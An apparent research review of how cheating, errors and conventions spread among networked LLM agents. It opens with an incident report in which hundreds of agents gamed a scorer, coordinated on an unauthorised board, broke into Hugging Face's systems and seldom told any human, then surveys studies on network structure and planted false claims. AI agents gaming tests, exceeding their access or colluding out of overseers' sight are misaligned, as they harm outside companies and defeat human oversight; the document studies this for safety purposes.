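Most of this work was based on a mistaken belief about the scorer. Within hours, the agents had a shortcut that produced the required answer for any task. They held back from using it because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not make it, and the shortcut would have earned full marks. Agents helped to spread the belief by warning newcomers on the board, but any agent that read the same paper might have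 made the same mistake alone.

Some agents hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the test was scored. Early on July 11, one of them gained access to data there, and another confirmed that the method worked and said so on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By that afternoon, most messages on the board were about the attack. About 700 agents joined, some perhaps only briefly. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, but Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

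The agents' acts became steadily more serious, from asking for help to cheating to attacking another company, as each success made a further step possible. Hugging Face had done nothing to the agents, so this was not escalation in the sense of two sides provoking each other.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and label every motive they found:

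| Stated motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in the hope of finding something useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program in their task restarted | 25 |
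| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check the labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, nearly all of these agents expected the attack to help with the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. That looks more like a shared incentive than contagion. But a motive doesn't show where an agent got the idea. Many had no clear account of how Hugging Face could help them, and it was already described on the board as a promising place to look. The reasons agents write down can also leave out the real cause. In Batra and colleagues' debates, many agents had changed their answer before writing any reasoning of their own.

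Agents also took risks that could not benefit them. Some of the board's experiments were likely to ruin the test run of whichever agent ran them, so coordinators had recruiters look for agents with little budget left. When one volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise and told it that its score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. The volunteer wrote that its gut was against it but that "fairness says go", and it apparently went ahead. An agent with a very large remaining budget also hesitated, then agreed after others told it to sacrifice its run.

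These cases concerned experiments to help the group cheat. There was little need to press anyone to take part in the attack itself. The agents' willingness may also have come partly from training. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this.

### Hesitation that rarely changed anything

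The agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Far more often, agents noted the problem and carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

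Messages on the board occasionally spread caution instead of rule-breaking, as the early warnings did in Vaid's experiments. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but raised the idea with the others first. Another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan. After a volunteer tried a risky experiment and never reported back, others warned everyone not to repeat it. But the agents were mostly cautious about particular steps, not about the attack as a whole.

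None of the agents tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the board instead. The Claude agents in Ozer et al.'s experiment usually reported a cheating colleague, but they had a user to report to at the end of their task.

### How reliable is the account?

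Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the transcript reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers therefore worry that the examples they saw may make the agents in the incident seem better organized, and their motives more innocent, than they were. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out.

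Just under a tenth of the agents' activity on the board is missing from the data, and the researchers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In tests, half of the reconstructed times were accurate to within about 12 seconds, but one was off by nine hours. The sharp rise in participation is probably real, since it involved hundreds of agents over hours, but the exact order in which agents joined is less certain.

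OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with Wijk and colleagues, and could remove non-public information. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, the removals did not affect their conclusions. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

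### Contagion, shared incentives or both?

Much of what the agents did would probably have happened without contagion. They ran mostly on one model, many had impossible tasks, and many had begun looking for ways to cheat before they found the board. An earlier set of agents had also used an unauthorized message board. OpenAI erased that board on July 6, but agents in the new runs were exchanging messages by the evening of July 8, before the main board existed. They had no memory of the earlier board, so they most likely came up with the idea independently.

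A harmless convention arose through both independent invention and copying. On July 9, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. A few more agents then set up mailboxes, and one of them looked at another's and wrote that it would use "this new convention". Judging from the messages alone, a reader would think all the mailboxes came from a single invention. Only the agents' reasoning shows that the second agent came up with the idea itself and that the later one copied it.

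The attack is hard to explain without contagion. Agents that had been working on many different projects turned to the same target within hours of an announcement, and those that found the board later joined quickly. They had all had the same incentive for days, so the incentive alone doesn't explain the timing. Some also cited their peers as a reason to continue. Agents spread abilities as well as ideas through the board, by sharing access and tools that most of them would not have obtained alone.

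An attack on this scale therefore seems to have needed both causes. The impossible tasks and the shared model made many agents receptive at once, and they found out where to go and got the means to attack from the board. The kind of contagion is less clear. The announcement showed agents that the attack could work, and the growing crowd showed them that others were willing to take part. Neither the rise to 90% nor the accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments separated these two influences. Comparing agents that joined straight after the announcement with those that first saw many others join might help.

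The 90% also applies only to agents on the board, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analysed left out agents that never found it. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board, and many of them must also have had impossible tasks. If OpenAI kept their transcripts, it could check how many tried to attack an outside company on their own.

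## Which network structures slow or limit the spread?

Every OpenAI agent that found the message board could read what hundreds of others had posted there. Developers can limit this exposure by giving each agent only a few contacts, avoiding hubs, or keeping teams apart. These limits can slow the spread of an error, but a structure that slows one kind of error may help another spread, and it may also slow corrections.

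### Number of links

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated naming games with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They used the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured for four models and eleven word pairs . They compared four networks, shown here for 10,000 agents:

| Network | Contacts per agent |
|---|---|
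| Well-mixed | All other agents |
| With hubs | 4 to 100, with an average of 8.6 |
| Nearly even | Mostly 4 or 5, with an average of 4.8 |
| Even | Exactly 4 |

With three of the four models, well-mixed groups agreed on a word fastest and groups with exactly four contacts per agent were slowest. For QwQ-32B, groups with four contacts per agent took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long to agree as well-mixed groups, depending on the word pair. With 16 contacts, they took at most 1.8 times as long for any word pair, and with 256 the difference almost disappeared. Limiting the number of contacts therefore slows agreement much only if the limit is very low.

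Part of the delay comes from neighbours who settle on their own word and keep confirming it to one another. Passaro and colleagues tested this on the network with hubs by giving agents new contacts before every encounter while keeping each agent's number of contacts the same. Groups then typically agreed 14% faster, and the ten slowest combinations of model and word pair took 45% less time.

Llama 3.1 70B agents, however, agreed faster in sparse networks than in well-mixed groups for three word pairs. For the pair "young" and "old", well-mixed groups of 1,000 or more never agreed, while groups with four fixed contacts per agent always did. This agreement depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly, because it disappeared when the software kept reshuffling the contacts. Cutting links can therefore let a group settle on a convention it would not otherwise reach.

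In rare cases, the network also changed which word won. Well-mixed groups of 1,000 GPT-4o agents chose "she" over "he" in 95% of runs, but when each agent had four contacts, "he" won 71% of runs. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every well-mixed run and "he" won every run with four contacts, so someone who tested only well-mixed groups would have predicted the wrong word for the four-contact network.

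To study errors instead of word choices, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in one of six agents running on Grok 4.3. Each of the other agents had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability between 74 and 90%. The false report had a stated reliability of 80%. The researchers varied how many contacts each agent had:

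| Contacts per agent | Contacts of the first agent that accepted its claim | Share of the other five agents that ever accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

In all 420 decisions, the model followed the more reliable source, or declined to choose when the two were equally reliable. One third of the agents that saw the false report therefore accepted it, whatever the network. Extra links spread the error only by showing it to more agents, and they had no further effect once every agent with a weak source had seen it. The experiment gives little evidence about how easily agents believe errors when they aren't told how reliable each source is.

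Extra links also matter less if agents do not send more messages. At the start of an outbreak, the number of agents that one agent misleads is roughly:

contacts × messages per contact × probability that a message convinces

If an agent sends three messages to each of four contacts, and each message has a 0.1 probability of passing on an error, the agent passes it on 1.2 times on average. The average is the same if the agent has twelve contacts but still sends only twelve messages. Niu and colleagues prove that under such a fixed message budget, the number of links does not affect whether a new error starts to grow, though it can affect how far the error gets. In their fixed-budget simulations, the probability of a large outbreak varied between 16 and 28% depending on the number of contacts, even though the average was the same. A developer who wants to contain errors could therefore limit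 messages as well as links.

### Hubs

Passaro and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a word that a group has already settled on. They ranked 10,000 agents by number of contacts and put the committed ones at the top of the ranking, at the bottom, or at random positions. The critical mass is the smallest share that changed the group's choice in at least half of the runs. For the network with hubs, the median critical masses were about 3%, 16% and 35%:

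| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass | Agents out of 10,000 | Average contacts of these agents | Their share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 260 | about 54 | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 1,600 | 8.6 | 16% |
| Agents with the fewest contacts | 34.9% | 3,490 | about 4.1 | 17% |

The last column helps to explain the others. In the simulation, the software picks a random link and the two agents at its ends play, so an agent with 54 contacts takes part in far more encounters than one with four. The committed agents' share of link ends is:

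share of agents × their average contacts / 8.64

where 8.64 is the average for the whole network. At the tipping point, this comes to about a sixth in all three cases. The same holds on the nearly even network, where the critical mass is 12.8% at random positions and 15.4% among agents with four contacts. Since the average there is 4.76 contacts, those 15.4% of agents hold 0.154 × 4 / 4.76, or 12.9%, of the link ends. The medians combine four models and many word pairs, so the match may be closer than it would be for any one of them. Still, it suggests that the share of encounters that committed agents take part in matters more than how many of them there are.

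The three positions ranked in the same order in every condition, but the size of the critical mass varied greatly. The average for hubs was 9%, well above the median, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. In 27 cases, committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population, but some Llama groups abandoned a word with no committed agents present.

As a convention formed, hubs usually reached a given rate of successful matches slightly earlier than agents with few contacts, but by then they had typically taken part in more than eight times as many encounters. A hub meets many agents with conflicting words, so it needs more encounters to settle on one word.

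Tests on well-mixed groups can overstate robustness. Every agent in such a group has the same contacts, so these tests cannot show that an attacker needs only 260 agents if they are in the right places. Even when placed at random, committed agents were often more effective in a network. With Phi-4, overturning the favoured word took 2,880 committed agents (28.8%) in a well-mixed group but only 1,280 (12.8%) in a group with four contacts per agent.

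A likely reason is that fixed contacts leave some agents surrounded. If 12.8% of agents are committed, every agent in a well-mixed group meets one in about 13% of its encounters. If each agent has four fixed contacts, the probability that at least two of them are committed is:

1 − 0.872⁴ − 4 × 0.128 × 0.872³ = 0.08

About 8% of the other agents therefore meet a committed agent in at least half of their encounters, so they can switch early and then help convert their neighbours. This explanation is incomplete, because Llama groups showed the opposite. To replace their favoured word, committed agents had to make up 23.7% of a well-mixed group and 30.7% of a group with four contacts per agent. For randomly placed agents, the four networks followed the expected order in five of the eight combinations of model and direction of change.

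Hubs seem to help false claims spread as well. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) found that in adversarial discussions, unsupported claims spread least when agents formed a ring, more when all were connected, and most in networks with hubs. The number of links does not explain this ranking, because the fully connected network has the most links. Claims may spread less there than in networks with hubs because each agent also hears from everyone who has not accepted the claim, as in Watts's dense networks, while many agents around a hub hear from few others.

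Routing messages through one agent can also limit the spread. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (*Mind Viruses*, 2026) found that ideas planted in one agent spread much less through a programming team when they had to pass through a single go-between. The ideas had been developed in teams without a go-between, so ideas developed in teams with one might spread further. A go-between that accepts an idea can pass it to the whole team, which makes it the agent most worth checking.

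### Clustering

Two sets of experiments on clustering point in opposite directions. Both compared clustered networks with random ones that had the same average number of links:

| | Banerjee and Moghaddas | Vaid |
|---|---|---|
| What could spread | A forecast of 36°C | A forbidden shortcut in code |
| Agents per network | 30 | 256 |
| Average contacts per agent | 6 | 6 |
| Planted at the start | 12% of agents | 1 agent |
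| Final reach in clustered networks | 67% | 26% |
| Final reach in random networks | 43% | 34% |

Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated networks in which each undecided agent repeatedly learned what share of its contacts believed the forecast. They ran 100 simulations for each type of network. Clustering also increased the spread with their second model (83% against 65%) and for claims about commuting times (62% against 48%).

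They had deliberately chosen a claim of middling plausibility. In their other simulations, plausible claims spread to nearly everyone and very implausible ones mostly died out. A claim between these extremes could spread throughout one group and fail in another that started under identical conditions. Clustering probably matters most for such borderline claims, because the outcomes for other claims are easy to predict.

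Vaid used live programming agents in twelve networks. Each agent saw the code that its six contacts had submitted in the previous round, but not whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating contact, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The gap between random and clustered networks is much less certain, because with only twelve networks the study had little power to detect one.

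If the gap is real, the difference between simple and complex contagion could explain why the two results disagree. Vaid's clustered networks were triangular grids. Suppose agent B copies a cheat from agent A. Two of B's other five contacts are also contacts of A and have already seen the cheat, so B can show it to only three new agents. In a random network, nearly all five are new. If each newly exposed agent cheats with probability 0.44, B's cheating leads to about 1.3 more cheaters on the grid and 2.2 in the random network.

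The overlap helps the claim spread if an agent needs to hear it from two sources before accepting it. On the grid, the two shared contacts hear the claim from both A and B, while in a random network B's contacts usually hear it only from B. Banerjee and Moghaddas say that their agents almost never accepted the claim without reinforcement, and Wan and colleagues found that clustering can help spread in such cases. In Vaid's team experiments, by contrast, a single accepted cheat was often enough for cheating to spread.

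Other differences between the studies could also explain their contrasting results. In four rounds, cheating that starts with one agent on the grid can spread at most four steps, so it can reach no more than 6 + 12 + 18 + 24 = 60 other agents. In a random network, four steps are enough to reach most of the 256 agents. The short duration therefore favoured spread in random networks, whereas Banerjee and Moghaddas gave their much smaller groups 15 time steps.

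Cheating also started with agents other than the planted cheat. Each network had 191 agents besides the 65 planted ones, and about 21 of them (11%) cheated. At most six of these could have seen the planted cheat, so the rest came up with the shortcut themselves. Seeing honest colleagues fail may have encouraged them, as it did in Vaid's team experiments. Because cheating started in so many places, the shape of the network affected its spread less than it would have if it had started with a single agent.

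Researchers could test this explanation by running the same agents on clustered and random networks until the spread stops. They would run one test with a shortcut that agents copy from a single peer and another with a claim that agents accept only from several peers. Until then, neither kind of network is a safe default.

### Group size and memory

It would be unwise to rely on a group's size to prevent it from agreeing on something wrong. De Marzo and colleagues measured how three models responded to majorities in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the models' tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or increased slightly, while their own bias tended to weaken. Large groups should therefore be at least as likely as small ones to get stuck on the option their members are biased against. In the earlier experiments with meaningless letters, most models followed the majority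 less strongly in larger groups, but those models were older and the task was different.

Size does not delay agreement much either. When Passaro and colleagues' Llama agents chose between "young" and "old" with four contacts each, groups of 1,000 typically agreed after 64 rounds and groups of 100,000 after 79. Each agent has two encounters per round on average, so agents in the larger groups needed only about a quarter more encounters each. The increase was larger on the nearly even network, from 108 to 267 rounds.

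An attacker who controls a fixed number of agents may find a larger population harder to attack. If the critical mass is 16%, the attacker needs 160 agents in a population of 1,000 and 16,000 in one of 100,000. This assumes that the percentage stays the same across population sizes, but Passaro and colleagues measured critical masses only in populations of 10,000 agents.

How much agents remember can matter as much as how they are linked. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with 16 agents, ten letters and eight networks. Every agent had three contacts and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Four of the networks were "decentralized", with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four were "centralized", which here means that they had tighter local groups and longer paths, not that they had hubs.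 The table shows how many encounters in the whole group took place before the number of letters in use settled down:

| Memory | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| 2 encounters | 419 | 926 |
| 10 encounters | 615 | 190 |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralized networks and sped it up in centralized ones. But a group can settle without agreeing on one letter. Centralized networks kept more letters in use than decentralized ones at every memory length, and longer memory left more letters in use in both. With a memory of ten, tight local groups quickly settled on their own letters and kept them.

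The agents' choices of letters help explain this, because they closely matched a rule in which each agent expects its partners to do what they mostly did in the encounters it remembers. Suppose an agent's memory contains only the letter P, and all its partners switch to Q. Q becomes the majority after two encounters if the agent remembers two, but only after six if it remembers ten. Long memory thus protects a local group from outside influence, whether that influence is an error or a correction.

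Agents that connected local groups matched their partners less often than other agents in the same network, especially when they had longer memories. They kept meeting agents that used different letters and, with longer memories, they remembered more of these mismatches. Agents in tightly clustered neighbourhoods matched their partners more often.

Checking only whether partners agree can miss a division in the group. In centralized networks with a memory of ten, 89% of late encounters were successful, even though several letters were still in use. Developers would need to compare agents from different parts of the network to notice the division.

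Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran the games only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. When they showed Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini 240 situations from the games, each chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time. The individual choices are therefore not unique to Gemini, though games among the other models might still develop differently.

### Populations of different models

*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of the network with that of the models. In the CoevolveSim simulation, 48 agents judged statements about medicines, such as whether doctors use terbutaline to treat asthma. For ten rounds, each agent saw a summary of its contacts' judgements and answered again. The researchers ran 2,560 simulations on two types of network, one random and one that allows more clustering.

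Network structure affected the spread of the most common view far less than mixing models did. When all agents ran on one general model, the share holding that view changed by at most 4 percentage points on average, even if the agents had different professional roles. In groups that also contained versions of the model trained on medicine, chemistry or other fields, about 70% initially held the most common view, and this share rose by 19 points in random networks and by 17 in the other networks.

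Some of this contrast arises because groups running on one model mostly began in complete or nearly complete agreement, so they could not agree much more. The mixed groups changed more but still ended with less agreement than the single-model groups with roles. Mixing therefore preserved some disagreement, even though discussion reduced it.

The small effect of the network fits Dhayalkar's comparison of fixed networks. Neither study linked agents according to their opinions, so most agents' contacts roughly resembled the whole population. Savcisens and colleagues could reproduce the level of consensus well from the agents' current views and the overall mix of opinions, and using the views of each agent's contacts instead did not improve the result. Savcisens and colleagues' study had no committed agents and did not compare networks with and without large hubs, so it does not contradict Passaro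 and colleagues' finding that position matters.

Mixing models does not reliably make agents harder to influence. Laustsen and colleagues compared how far models shifted when the dissenting peer ran on the same model or a different one. In mixed pairs, the influence on GPT-OSS 20B was 17 to 79% lower, depending on the task, while that on Llama 3.3 70B was 13 to 27% higher. The other models showed smaller differences.

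These figures cover only cases in which the two agents disagreed. Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so they often agree on a wrong answer and neither has the correct one to pass on. A mixed group can therefore catch more errors, even if some of its members are easier to sway. Developers would have to test the combination they plan to use, because how each model behaves among its own copies does not predict how the mixed group will behave.

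### What cutting links costs

Agents also send warnings and corrections over the links that spread bad behavior. In half of Vaid's experiment, the 64 honest agents planted in a network also posted warnings about the faulty test. After three rounds, 12% of the other agents cheated, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

Conditions favoured the warnings. A quarter of the agents were there to give them, so if those agents were placed at random, an agent with six contacts had an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) of being linked to at least one. With two contacts, the chance would have been 44%. The system had also not accepted any cheat, and in Vaid's team experiments warnings were much less effective once a team had accepted one. Ozer and colleagues found that ordinary agents may not warn their colleagues at all. A warning in each agent's instructions does not depend on links or on other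 agents, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief one made agents almost immune to ideas the researchers had planted.

Changing the network after an error has taken over may be too late. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment on hysteresis, the remaining agents went on believing a claim after its last committed believer had gone. Cutting links among them would probably not have helped, because these agents respond to the share of their contacts that believe the claim. If all of an agent's contacts believe it, reducing them from six to two still leaves the agent with unanimous support. The agents would need new links to others that never accepted the claim, or to a source that can refute it.

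Niu and colleagues calculated when a network can have enough links for accuracy without having so many that errors grow. Suppose each agent combines its own answer with those of its contacts by majority vote, and each answer is right 65% of the time, independently of the others. To be right at least 90% of the time, an agent needs 16 contacts. Suppose also that an agent with a false claim passes it to each contact 0.12 times on average before correcting itself, and that a recipient accepts it with probability *q*. The number of agents it misleads is then:

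contacts × 0.12 × *q*

If *q* is one third, 16 contacts give 0.64, so most errors die out. The number stays below 1 up to 24 contacts, so a range of 16 to 24 is workable. If *q* is two thirds, 16 contacts give 1.28. No network can then be accurate and also contain errors, because accuracy requires more links than containment allows.

In simulations with 32 agents and 16 contacts each, an error reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs when *q* was one third and in 26.6% when it was two thirds. With 30 contacts each, these figures rose to 19.6% and 58.4%.

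Assuming independent answers makes the range wider than it would be for copies of one model. Copies need more contacts to reach the same accuracy, and if their errors are similar enough, no number of contacts is enough.

The calculation also gives a reason to improve the agents' checks before removing their links. Halving *q* from two thirds to one third reduces the spread as much as halving the number of contacts, but each agent can still use 16 other answers.
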